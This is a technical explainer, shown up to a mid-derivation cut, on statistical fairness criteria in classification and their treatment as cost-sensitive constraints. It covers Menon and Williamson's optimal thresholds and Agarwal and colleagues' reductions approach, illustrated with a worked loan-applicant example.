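# Fairness criteria as constraints in cost-sensitive learning, and where the common form breaks down

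## The fairness criteria and the learning problem they constrain

Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that deals with group differences in automated yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or label a defendant high-risk. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of equal treatment. Most require some rate, such as the share of applicants a lender approves, to be the same in every group. In the 2010s, researchers often paired a definition with its own training method, and many of these methods worked for only one type of model. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a large family of these definitions fits a single constrained learning problem, which an ordinary learning algorithm can solve as long as it accepts a separate weight for each training example.

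A rate is an average. If the quantity averaged is a penalty for an unwanted decision, the rate is an expected loss, the kind of quantity that learning algorithms already minimise.

### Classifiers, scores and losses

X is what a lender knows about an applicant, and Y is what the lender wants to predict, with a value of 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. A is the protected attribute, a recorded characteristic such as race, sex or age band that divides applicants into groups. A classifier is a function that turns X into a prediction Ŷ, which is also 1 or 0. Most classifiers first compute a score, a number that rises with the likelihood that Y = 1, and then predict 1 for everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. An attribute-aware classifier may use A when it predicts, while the developers of an attribute-blind classifier may use A only during training.

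A loss function lets us compare classifiers by assigning a number to each combination of predicted label Ŷ and true label Y. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The average loss over the population is called the expected loss, or risk, and under 0-1 loss it equals the error rate. Suppose the score is the true probability p that Y = 1 given X. Accepting an applicant is then wrong with probability 1 − p and rejecting them is wrong with probability p, so the fewest errors come from accepting everyone with p above 1/2 and rejecting everyone else. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan start from this fact in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. The rule that minimizes risk when the true probabilities are known is called the Bayes-optimal rule.

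### Two groups of applicants

An invented population of loan applicants, 100 in group a and 100 in group b, illustrates the definitions. The lender's only information about an applicant's chance of repaying is which of three bands the applicant is in. In both groups, that chance is 0.9 in the top band, 0.6 in the middle band and 0.2 in the bottom band. The groups differ only in how many applicants are in each band.

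| | Top band (0.9) | Middle band (0.6) | Bottom band (0.2) | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 40 | 40 | 20 | 64 | 36 |
| Group b | 10 | 30 | 60 | 39 | 61 |

The last two columns are computed by treating the chances as exact shares, so group a has 36 + 24 + 4 = 64 people who would repay and group b has 9 + 18 + 12 = 39. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are truly positive, which is 0.64 for group a and 0.39 for group b.

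With a threshold of 1/2, the lender accepts the top and middle bands and rejects the bottom one. This selects 80 people from group a and 40 from group b. A confusion table sorts the results by the lender's decision and the true outcome.

| | Accepted, would repay | Accepted, would default | Rejected, would repay | Rejected, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 60 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Group b | 27 | 13 | 12 | 48 |

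The rule makes 49 errors on 200 applicants. It approves 20 + 13 bad loans and turns away 4 + 12 good customers. No rule based on band and group makes fewer errors, because this one already gives every applicant the more likely label.

### Five criteria for the same rule

Demographic parity requires all groups to have the same selection rate, the share of the group that the classifier labels positive: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). It is also called statistical parity, group fairness and equal acceptance rate (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020, *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*). The criterion does not depend on the true label, so a perfect classifier violates it when base rates differ. For example, a lender who predicted every outcome correctly would accept 64 people from a and 39 from b. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) criticize the criterion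 for this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed two alternatives that compare people with the same true label. Equal opportunity requires the same true-positive rate in all groups, so those who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). Equalized odds also requires the same false-positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b). The second equation alone is false-positive parity, which *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) calls "predictive equality". A perfect classifier satisfies all three criteria.

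Predictive parity conditions on the predicted label instead of the true one. Among the people the classifier labels positive, the share who are truly positive must be the same in every group: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b). That share is the precision, or positive predictive value, and for the lender it is the repayment rate on approved loans.

The difference between two groups in the rate that a criterion compares is the gap. The lender's rule has a gap under every criterion.

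| Criterion | Rate compared | Group a | Group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 80/100 = 0.80 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Equal opportunity | True-positive rate | 60/64 = 0.94 | 27/39 = 0.69 | 0.25 |
| False-positive parity | False-positive rate | 20/36 = 0.56 | 13/61 = 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Equalized odds | Both of the rates above | 0.94 and 0.56 | 0.69 and 0.21 | 0.25 and 0.34 |
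| Predictive parity | Precision | 60/80 = 0.75 | 27/40 = 0.675 | 0.075 |

So a critic of the lender can correctly cite a gap of 40 percentage points while the lender correctly cites one of 7.5. A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica found false-positive rates of 44.9% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, as reproduced in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Oneto and Chiappa, 2020). A positive label is unfavorable here, so the group with the higher false-positive rate is worse off. The tool's maker replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, which was also true, at least approximately and at the cutoffs of interest.

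The disagreement was no accident of that tool. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote down the equation that connects the quantities within any one group. With base rate p, precision PPV, true-positive rate TPR and false-positive rate FPR,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

For group a this gives (0.64/0.36) × (0.25/0.75) × 0.9375 = 0.556, which matches the table. The equation implies that two groups with the same precision but different base rates cannot have both equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates, except in degenerate cases such as perfect prediction. In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

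### A false-positive rate is an average loss

A group's false-positive rate is an average loss over the people in that group who would default, where the loss is 1 if the person gets a loan and 0 otherwise. In group a, 20 of the 36 people who would default get loans, so the rate is 20/36, or 0.556. In group b, it is 13/61. The error rate is also an average loss, but it counts both kinds of mistake and averages over everyone.

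The other rates work the same way with a different set of people. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) tabulates many of them, each built from the proportion of some subset of the data that the classifier labels positive. The subset is all of group a for its selection rate, and the truly positive members of a for its true-positive rate. The analyst can list these subsets before training starts, so the numbers 100, 64 and 36 do not change with the lender's decisions. Predictive parity does not have this form, because precision divides by 80, the number of people the rule itself selected.

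### Unequal costs

A lender may well consider a default worse than a lost customer. Cost-sensitive classification gives each example its own cost for being labelled 0 and its own cost for being labelled 1. In the simplest case, these costs depend only on the true label. Suppose a bad loan costs 2 and a lost customer costs 1. Accepting someone with repayment probability p has expected cost 2(1 − p) and rejecting them has expected cost p, so accepting is cheaper only when p exceeds 2/3. The middle band, at 0.6, is no longer accepted. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scales the costs so that a false positive costs α and a false negative costs 1 − α, which makes the optimal threshold α, here 2/3.

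An algorithm that only minimises plain errors can also solve this problem if we reweight its training examples. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves the general formula. Giving every negative example a weight of 2 moves the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3. Ten applicants from the middle band then contribute 6 units of positive evidence and 8 of negative, so a learner that goes with the majority rejects them. But the theorem concerns ideal decisions, and a real learning algorithm may not respond to weights as the theorem implies. Elkan argued that reweighting has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners produce, and recommended estimating probabilities from the unaltered data and moving the threshold afterwards.

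Costs can also vary from person to person. In Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the amount of that transaction. Agarwal and colleagues need costs that can vary in this way. They give example i a cost C⁰ for label 0 and a cost C¹ for label 1, then convert the pair into an ordinary weighted example. The target is the label with the lower cost, and the weight is |C⁰ − C¹|, so an example with nearly equal costs has little effect on learning.

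### The price of a gap

Adding a fairness criterion makes this a constrained problem: find the classifier with the lowest error rate among those whose gap is zero, or at most some ε. The standard way to handle a constraint is to replace it with a price. The learner minimises

error rate + λ × (gap − ε),

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier, the charge per unit of gap. A classifier that stays under the limit earns a small credit and one that exceeds it pays. Since a gap can run in either direction, Agarwal and colleagues write each equality as two inequalities and give each its own multiplier.

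Suppose the lender in the example is attribute-aware and aims for demographic parity with ε = 0. Turning down one middle-band applicant from group a adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 expected errors, or 0.001 to the error rate over 200 people, and narrows the selection gap by 0.01. The reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error when λ exceeds 0.1. The same is true for each of the 40 people in that band, so the lender turns them all down. Both groups then have a selection rate of 0.40, and the expected errors rise from 49 to 57. When λ is below 0.1, the lender keeps the original rule and accepts the penalty for the gap.

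Song and colleagues let the decision maker choose λ, whereas Agarwal and colleagues fix the permitted gap and let the algorithm search for the multipliers. Cotter and colleagues also prefer to start from constraints, because a limit such as "at least 80% recall in India" keeps its meaning however many other goals the developer adds, while hand-picked penalty weights interact in ways that are hard to predict. That seems right for anyone who has to justify the result to an outsider, since a regulator can discuss a permitted gap of five points but usually not a λ of 0.1.

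### Three meanings of "relaxation"

Papers in this field say that they "relax" a fairness constraint, and they can mean three quite different things by it.

Adding slack changes the constraint from gap = 0 to |gap| ≤ ε. Makhlouf and colleagues describe this kind of relaxation in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), applying the tolerance to either the difference between two rates or their ratio. With a ratio and a tolerance of 0.2, demographic parity becomes the "four-fifths rule" of US employment guidelines, under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. The lender's original rule fails because its ratio is 0.40/0.80, or 50%. Some slack is hard to avoid, because exact parity on a finite sample does not guarantee exact parity in the population. Agarwal and colleagues add an allowance for sampling error to the gap the user permits.

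Surrogate relaxation changes what a fairness constraint measures. The 0-1 loss jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a small change in the model's parameters usually changes no one's label, and a gradient-based algorithm has no direction to move in. A surrogate loss is a continuous, usually convex function that replaces it. For a person whose true label is positive and whose score, measured from the threshold, is f, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − f) and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−f)). Both fall smoothly or in straight lines as the score improves. Developers can make the same substitution inside the fairness constraint, most crudely by replacing the accept-or-reject decision with the score itself. Suppose the lender's score is the repayment probability minus 1/2, so that the bands score 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. The average score is 0.14 in group a and −0.11 in group b, which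 gives a surrogate gap of 0.25, while the true selection gap is 0.40. If the score of group a's middle band drops to −0.1, those 40 people are rejected and the true gap falls to zero, but the surrogate gap is still 0.17.

Mixing lets the learner choose at random among several classifiers. If the lender randomly picks one of two rules for each applicant, the expected error rate and selection rates are weighted averages of the two rules' rates, so the lender can achieve any point on the line between them. For example, the original rule has a gap of 0.40 and makes 49 errors, while the rule that turns down group a's middle band has a gap of 0 and makes 57 errors. Using the original rule with probability 1/4 and the other rule otherwise gives a gap of 0.10 and 55 expected errors.

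Slack and mixing are worth distinguishing partly because they interact. Suppose the lender is allowed a gap of 0.10 but must give everyone in the same group and band the same decision. Every such rule within the limit makes at least 57 errors, so the slack does not reduce errors unless the lender may also randomise. Slack can also remove the need to randomise. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) shows a case in which the best rule needs randomisation under exact equalized odds but not under a slack of 0.05.

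Many methods combine two of the three kinds of relaxation. Agarwal and colleagues use slack and mixing and keep the true rates in the constraint. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, define a permitted gap τ, which is slack, but the relaxations criticized in the title are surrogates. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) likewise sets a tolerance κ on the ratio of two selection rates and replaces the rates with two convex surrogates. Hardt and colleagues use the word in a fourth sense when they call equal opportunity a "relaxation" of equalized odds. Equal opportunity drops the false-positive half of the requirement, which makes it a different criterion.

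## 2009 to 2017: fairness measures rewritten as cost-sensitive risks

### Separate methods, 2009 to 2016

The first fair classifiers mostly aimed at demographic parity, which their designers pursued by altering the training data or one particular type of model. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders began this work in 2009. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011), they measured discrimination by the selection-rate gap. In their worked example, four of five men and two of five women get a job, so the gap is 0.40, the same as the lender's.

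Their "massaging" method edits the training labels. The developer ranks people by score, relabels the highest-scoring negatives of the disadvantaged group as positive, and relabels an equal number of the other group's lowest-scoring positives as negative. The number of pairs to change is the gap between the groups' positive-label rates times n_a·n_b/n, where n_a and n_b are the group sizes and n is their sum. The hiring example needs one pair. The lender's records, with repayment rates of 0.64 and 0.39, need 12.5 pairs, rounded up to 13.

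Cleaning the labels does not guarantee a fairer classifier. In the lender's data, massaging relabels 12 middle-band defaulters from group b as repayers and 9 middle-band repayers from group a as defaulters, with the other changes in the top and bottom bands. The two groups' label rates are then almost equal. But most middle-band applicants (45 of 70) still have positive labels, so a learner that uses only the bands accepts the same people as before and the gap stays at 0.40. Kamiran and Calders claimed only that a classifier trained on cleaned data is likely to discriminate less, and they tested this by experiment.

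Their "reweighing" method keeps the labels unchanged and weights each example so that group and label are independent in the weighted data. For the lender, a repayer in group b gets a weight of 1.32 and a repayer in group a gets 0.80. These weights depend only on the training data, so the developer computes them once, without checking them against the classifier's actual gap.

Kamiran and Calders also studied how little accuracy a developer must lose to close a gap. If the developer flips decisions at random within a group, accuracy falls in a straight line as the gap shrinks. With scores, the developer can lose less accuracy by setting a separate cut-off for each group, which flips the least certain decisions first. The lender could reach demographic parity by turning down 40 of group a's 80 accepted applicants at random, which adds 20 expected errors. Turning down the 40 in the middle band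 adds only 8. Kamiran and Calders nevertheless ruled out separate cut-offs for their own classifier because they wanted it to predict without using the protected attribute.

Other methods depended on the model. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer (2010) proposed three ways to modify naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier: adjusting its probability of a positive decision, training one model per group and balancing the two, or adding a hidden variable for the label that an unbiased process would have produced. In 2012 Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues added to the training objective a penalty on statistical dependence between the prediction and the protected attribute, which they called a "prejudice remover".

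With so many procedures, it was hard to tell why a fair classifier had lost accuracy. The method might be poor, or the criterion might reduce accuracy on that population under any method. To distinguish these cases, researchers needed to know the best possible classifier under a given fairness limit, which required a form of the criterion that they could analyse. Menon and Williamson (2017) gave such a form for demographic parity and equal opportunity in *The cost of fairness in classification*, a preprint that became the conference paper *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (2018).

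### The decision as a guess about the group

Menon and Williamson treat the group as the label to predict. Suppose an onlooker sees only the lender's decisions and guesses that accepted applicants are in group a and rejected applicants are in group b. The onlooker wrongly places 20% of group a in b and 40% of group b in a. With a as the positive label, these are a false-negative rate of 0.20 and a false-positive rate of 0.40. Their average, the balanced error, is 0.30. A coin toss has a balanced error of 0.50, so the lender's decisions carry some information about the group.

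The balanced error determines the selection-rate gap. Group a's selection rate is 1 − FNR, where FNR is the share of a that the onlooker misplaces, and group b's is FPR, the share of b that the onlooker misplaces. Therefore

gap = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − 2 × balanced error.

For the lender this is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, as expected. Demographic parity holds exactly when the decisions predict the group no better than a coin toss.

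If the gap can be at most ε, the balanced error must be at least (1 − ε)/2. For example, a permitted gap of 0.10 requires a balanced error of at least 0.45. The second lemma of the 2017 preprint reverses this inequality, perhaps because a large selection ratio indicates fairness while a large difference indicates unfairness. The mistake does not affect the optimal classifiers that Menon and Williamson derive later.

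The same equation covers equal opportunity when applied only to people who would repay. The onlooker then assigns 4 of the 64 people in group a and 27 of the 39 in group b to the wrong group. The balanced error is 0.377, so the true-positive gap is 1 − 2 × 0.377, or about 0.25.

### The four-fifths ratio

In the same notation, the ratio behind the four-fifths rule is FPR / (1 − FNR) when group a has the higher selection rate. The lender's ratio is 0.5. Requiring this ratio to be at least τ looks harder to handle, because the classifier affects both the top and the bottom of the fraction. But τ is a fixed number, so we can multiply out the denominator:

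FPR ≥ τ × (1 − FNR), or equivalently τ × FNR + FPR ≥ τ.

Dividing by 1 + τ and writing c = 1/(1 + τ) gives

(1 − c) × FNR + c × FPR ≥ 1 − c.

The left side is a balanced cost-sensitive risk, the sum of the two error rates, each weighted by the cost of that mistake, regardless of group size. At τ = 0.8, c is 5/9, and the risk has to be at least 4/9, or 0.444. The lender's risk is (4/9) × 0.20 + (5/9) × 0.40 = 0.311, so the lender fails. At τ = 0.5, c is 2/3 and the lender's risk is exactly the required minimum of 1/3, as it should be, because the lender's ratio is exactly 0.5.

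The unequal costs matter because the plain balanced error can miss disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that disadvantages one group without mentioning it. Michael Feldman and colleagues had related the ratio to this error in 2015, hoping to certify datasets as free of disparate impact. Menon and Williamson show that a balanced error of at most ε guarantees a ratio of at most 2ε, but that a high balanced error does not guarantee a high ratio. If a lender accepts 2% of group a and nobody from group b, its balanced error is 0.49, close to the 0.5 of a coin toss, but its ratio is zero. The cost-sensitive risk with c = 5/9 is 0.436, below the required 0.444, so it correctly detects the disparity.

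For the ratio, though, the risk shows only whether a classifier passes at one chosen τ, not how good its ratio is. Suppose one lender accepts 20% of group a and 10% of group b, and another accepts everyone in a and 60% of b. The second lender has the better ratio, 0.6 against 0.5, but its risk at c = 5/9 is 0.333, further below the required minimum than the first lender's 0.411. The ratio and the risk share only one level set, the boundary between passing and failing, so a developer who changes τ must also change c. The difference in selection rates needs no such adjustment, because it equals 1 minus twice the balanced error at every level.

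The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, and its legal standing in the United States weakened in 2026. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department found the guidelines' framework inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, according to the law firm NT Lakis in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The federal personnel office dropped its references to the guidelines from July 31. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent its own proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the commission projected final action in November 2026 but had not yet issued a final rule. The algebra works for any τ, so a developer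 or court that prefers another threshold can use the same constraint.

### Subtracting one risk from another

A fair classifier should predict repayment well and predict the group badly. Menon and Williamson therefore minimise

risk of mispredicting the target − λ × risk of mispredicting the group.

The minus sign is unusual because a large group risk is desirable here. Engineers balancing two goals in machine learning normally add two losses and try to make both small.

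The subtraction causes no difficulty with true error rates. Menon and Williamson allow mixing, where the classifier accepts each person with some probability between 0 and 1, and both risks are linear in those probabilities. Replacing the error rates with convex surrogates creates two problems. Subtracting a convex function usually leaves a function that isn't convex, so an optimiser can get stuck. Fairness also requires many mistakes in predicting the group, which a large surrogate loss does not guarantee. Hinge loss, for example, is never below 0-1 loss, so a small hinge loss guarantees few mistakes, but a large one can occur with few mistakes too.

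Requiring the onlooker to guess the group badly can also allow a rule with a large gap. Suppose the lender reverses every decision and accepts only the bottom band. It now accepts 20% of group a and 60% of group b, so the gap changes from 0.40 to −0.40. The onlooker's balanced error rises to 0.70, above the 0.45 required for a permitted gap of 0.10, but anyone who expected the reversal could guess the group as well as before. Menon and Williamson call such a rule an "anti-classifier".

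The remedy is to bound the balanced error above and below. If a gap of ε is permitted in either direction, the balanced error must lie between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2, which is 0.45 to 0.55 for ε = 0.10. Each bound has its own nonnegative multiplier, and the λ in the objective is the difference between the two. It can be negative, which happens when the unconstrained classifier favours group b.

For the ratio, Menon and Williamson require both the classifier and its reversal to pass, which keeps the cost-sensitive risk between 1 − c and c. The reversed classifier's ratio compares rejection rates, so this test differs from the four-fifths rule applied in both directions. A lender that accepts 10% of group a and 20% of group b passes the two-sided test at τ = 0.8, since the rejection rates are 0.90 and 0.80. It fails the four-fifths rule because a's selection rate is half of b's. To catch this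 case, a developer has to swap the groups and add a separate constraint, c × FNR + (1 − c) × FPR ≤ c.

### The optimal classifier

The best classifier for the combined objective follows from looking at one applicant at a time. Let η(x) be the chance that an applicant with features x would repay, and η̄(x) the chance that the applicant belongs to group a. A bad loan costs c and a lost customer costs 1 − c. If the lender accepts this applicant with probability f, the expected cost is

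(1 − c) × η × (1 − f) + c × (1 − η) × f = (1 − c) × η + (c − η) × f.

The group risk has the same form, with η̄ in place of η and its own cost parameter c̄ in place of c. After subtracting λ times the group risk, the part of the objective that depends on f is

−[η(x) − c − λ(η̄(x) − c̄)] × f.

To minimize this, the lender accepts when the bracket is positive and rejects when it is negative. If the bracket is zero, any f is equally good. When λ = 0, the lender follows the ordinary rule of accepting when η exceeds c. A positive λ raises the threshold for applicants who probably belong to group a and lowers it for those who probably belong to b, by an amount that depends on how strongly their features indicate their group.

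For an attribute-aware lender, η̄ is 1 in group a and 0 in group b, so the formula reduces to one threshold per group, c + λ(1 − c̄) for a and c − λc̄ for b. To penalize the selection-rate gap itself, c̄ must equal group a's share of the population, which is 1/2 in the example. With c = 1/2 and λ = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.6 for group a and 0.4 for group b.

| λ | Threshold for a | Threshold for b | Selection rates | Gap | Expected errors |
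|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.40 | 49 |
| Just above 0.2 | Just above 0.60 | Just below 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0 | 57 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.40 and 1.00 | −0.60 | 93 |

When λ is exactly 0.2, group a's middle band sits on its threshold, and the lender is indifferent between accepting and rejecting it. This is the same break-even point as the penalty of 0.1 per unit of gap in the earlier calculation. The numbers differ because a wrong label now has a weight of 1/2 and a unit of gap changes the group risk by only 1/4. The last row shows what happens when a developer sets λ too high and leaves out the limit on the other side. The lender accepts all of group b and makes 93 errors, and the gap is larger than it was at the start.

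The tie at 0.2 also shows that finding the right λ may not be enough. Accepting none, a quarter or all of group a's middle band gives the same combined objective, but produces gaps of 0, 0.10 and 0.40. A lender with a permitted gap of 0.10 still has to choose what share of the band to accept. Menon and Williamson prove that, when the features take finitely many values, some λ reproduces the constrained problem's optimal value, but they warn that not every minimiser at that λ solves the constrained problem.

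An attribute-blind lender in this population sees only the band, so any change to how it treats a band affects both groups. The chance of belonging to group a is 40/50 in the top band, 40/70 in the middle and 20/80 at the bottom. As λ rises, the lender keeps its original rule until λ reaches 1.2, then starts accepting the bottom band. Once it accepts everyone, the gap is zero and it makes 97 errors. Demographic parity therefore adds 48 errors for this lender, six times the 8 it adds when the lender can use the attribute.

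Equal opportunity changes the formula because only people who would repay count towards the gap. An applicant with a high η is more likely to be one of them, so the correction multiplies η instead of adding to the threshold. Let π be the overall share of people who would repay, and let η̄₁(x) be the chance that an applicant with features x belongs to group a, given that the applicant would repay. The lender accepts when

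η(x) × [1 − (λ/π)(η̄₁(x) − c̄)] > c.

In the example, π is 103/200 and c̄ is group a's share of the repayers, 64/103. At λ = 0.2, an attribute-aware lender gets thresholds of about 0.59 for group a and 0.40 for group b, and no decision changes. Group a's threshold reaches its middle band when λ is about 0.227. Rejecting that whole band would lower a's true-positive rate to 36/64 = 0.56, below b's 0.69. To equalise the rates, the lender accepts about 35% of the band at random, which brings the expected errors to about 54. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, later proved that group-wise thresholds, with possible randomisation at the threshold, remain optimal in a broader setting.

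### What fairness costs

Menon and Williamson define the fairness frontier as the smallest increase in risk needed to meet a given fairness requirement. It depends on the population and the features, so better training methods cannot lower it, though a practical method may increase risk by more.

For the attribute-aware lender, each 0.10 cut in the selection-rate gap adds 2 expected errors, up to 8 for full demographic parity. In general, the frontier for a cost-sensitive criterion is convex, so each equal tightening of the limit adds at least as much risk as the one before. The proof uses a 50/50 random mixture of the best classifiers for two different limits. This mixture meets the limit halfway between the two and has the average of the two classifiers' risks, so the best classifier for the halfway limit has at most that risk.

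The curve of expected errors against fairness can fail to be convex when fairness is measured as a ratio of selection rates. To reach a ratio of τ between 0.5 and 1, the lender has to cut group a's selection rate to 0.40/τ, which adds 16 − 8/τ expected errors. Raising the ratio from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 5.3 errors, but raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds only 2.7. Someone who extrapolated from the first step would overestimate the errors added by full parity.

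A fairness requirement does not reduce accuracy when the most accurate classifier already meets it. Whether that classifier meets it depends on how closely the people likely to repay match the people likely to be in group a. Menon and Williamson show that the unconstrained classifier's group risk is the sum of two terms. One is the lowest group risk that any classifier could achieve with those features, which is large when the features predict group membership poorly. The other is the average of |η̄ − c̄| over the applicants for whom η − c and η̄ − c̄ have opposite signs, such as likely repayers who are probably in group b.

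The example has none of these mismatches when the lender is attribute-blind. Applicants in the top and middle bands are more likely than not to repay, and also more likely than not to belong to group a. In the bottom band, both are less likely than not. The rule that accepts the top and middle bands is therefore the best way to predict both repayment and group membership from the band, and no rule based on bands alone could produce a gap above 0.40.

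Menon and Williamson illustrate the opposite tendency with a single feature x, spread evenly from −1 to 1. Everyone above 0 has a positive label, and everyone above some point t belongs to one group. At t = 0, the label and group membership coincide, so a perfectly accurate classifier has a gap of 1. As t rises, some people outside the group also have positive labels, and the classifier's gap falls to 1/(1 + t).

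When a fairness requirement changes decisions, each changed decision adds |η − c| to the cost-sensitive risk, which is the distance between that person's probability η and the ordinary threshold c.

All of these accuracy losses are calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. If the labels come from a biased process, such as past hiring decisions, a classifier that agrees with them less often may not be worse. Kamiran and Calders conceded that insisting on high accuracy is debatable in that case, but saw no alternative that avoided guessing which labels were wrong.

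### Two logistic regressions and the German credit data

A developer can train a classifier from the optimal formula by fitting one model to estimate η and another to estimate η̄, for instance by logistic regression, and combining the estimates in the bracket. An attribute-aware classifier needs only the model for η. Changing λ moves the thresholds without retraining, so the developer can try many trade-offs with little extra computation. A limit on the ratio also requires tuning c̄, again without retraining.

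Menon and Williamson tested their results on the German credit dataset, using whether a person was older than 25 as the protected attribute. They first checked the ratio constraint by training models to predict the age group, corrupting varying shares of the training labels to get models of different quality, and comparing each model's ratio on test data with its cost-sensitive risk. The two agreed perfectly at τ = 0.8. This agreement was guaranteed because the equivalence is an algebraic identity that holds on any sample, so the experiment illustrates the result more than it tests it.

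Menon and Williamson trained one logistic regression to predict the credit label and another to predict the age group, then compared the combined classifier with a method by Bilal Zafar and colleagues. That method uses surrogate relaxation, limiting the covariance between the protected attribute and the classifier's score. They varied each method's tuning parameter and plotted the balanced error on the credit label against the selection-rate gap. The two methods were generally competitive, but the pair of regressions had lower error at the strictest fairness levels.

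On 10,000 synthetic examples, the pair of regressions instead did slightly worse at strict levels. Menon and Williamson suspected that plain logistic regression was estimating the probabilities badly because it can only draw straight boundaries and the synthetic data needed curved ones. When they gave both methods quadratic features, the pair of regressions did slightly better. The formula is optimal for the true η and η̄. If a developer has only estimates of them, the errors in those estimates carry over to the classifier.

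## 2018: fair learning reduced to a series of reweighted classification problems

Agarwal and colleagues' method trains an ordinary classifier, measures its fairness gaps on the training data, reweights the examples and trains again. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of the trained classifiers. It does not need estimates of η and η̄, the two probabilities in Menon and Williamson's rule. The model can be a linear rule, a decision tree or a neural network. The protected attribute enters through the weights, so the finished classifier can be attribute-blind.

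### One matrix inequality

Agarwal and colleagues write a fairness criterion as

Mμ(h) ≤ c.

Here h is the classifier and μ(h) is a list of averages. Each is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the prediction itself, over a set of people called an event. The quantity can depend on the classifier's prediction, but the event cannot. M is a matrix of fixed coefficients that turns the averages into comparisons, and c lists the largest value allowed for each comparison.

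For demographic parity with two groups, M has four rows, and the averages are the selection rates of group a, group b and both groups combined. The lender's original rule has rates of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.60.

| Comparison | Value for the original rule |
|---|---|
| Group a's rate minus the overall rate | 0.20 |
| Overall rate minus group a's rate | −0.20 |
| Group b's rate minus the overall rate | −0.20 |
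| Overall rate minus group b's rate | 0.20 |

If c is zero, none of the four values may be positive, so both groups must match the overall rate. Raising the entries of c allows the groups' rates to differ from the overall rate.

Equalized odds needs eight rows and six averages: the true-positive and false-positive rates of group a, group b and the whole population. The original rule has an overall true-positive rate of 87/103, or 0.84, and an overall false-positive rate of 33/97, or 0.34. The largest violation is in group a's false-positive rate, which is 0.22 above the overall rate. Equal opportunity keeps only the four rows for people who would repay. A developer can also stack the rows of several criteria, though Agarwal and colleagues warn that the guarantees they prove become vacuous if the criteria contradict each other. Predictive parity does not fit this form, for the reason given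 earlier.

Comparing each group with the overall mean keeps the matrix small. Ten groups need 20 rows for demographic parity, while comparing every pair in both directions would take 90. But a limit of ε on each comparison allows two groups to differ by up to 2ε, if one is ε above the mean and the other ε below. The lender's two groups are equal in size, so they are equally far from the mean and the gap between them is twice the deviation. A lender who sets ε = 0.20, expecting a gap of at most 0.20, can therefore keep the original rule and its gap of 0.40. The discrepancy is smaller when one of two groups is much larger than the other. If group b were a tenth of all applicants, its deviation would be nine-tenths of the gap, and the gap could not exceed 1.11ε.

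### Mixing over classifiers

The next step is relaxation in the sense of mixing. A mixed classifier Q gives each h a probability Q(h), draws one of them for each prediction and applies it. Its error rate and its averages are then weighted sums:

err(Q) = Σ Q(h) err(h) and μ(Q) = Σ Q(h) μ(h).

The second equation holds because the events are fixed. The objective and the constraints are now linear in Q, and the set of all mixtures is convex, so the learning problem is a linear programme, although it has one variable for every classifier in the family.

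Without randomisation, the attribute-aware lender gained nothing from a permitted gap of 0.10, and it also gains nothing from a gap of 0.20, which corresponds to ε = 0.10. If the lender accepts a random half of group a's middle band, it expects 53 errors, whereas no threshold rule within the limit makes fewer than 57.

Mixing matters more under equalized odds. Without it, the only rules based on group and band that meet the criterion exactly are accepting everyone, which makes 97 errors, and accepting no one, which makes 103. The best mixed rule accepts everyone in the top band, 16% of group a's middle band and 85% of group b's middle band. It gives both groups a true-positive rate of 0.62 and a false-positive rate of 0.18, with about 57 expected errors.

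### A game over prices

To solve the constrained problem, Agarwal and colleagues give each row of M its own multiplier and form the Lagrangian

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λₖ × (row k of Mμ(Q) − cₖ).

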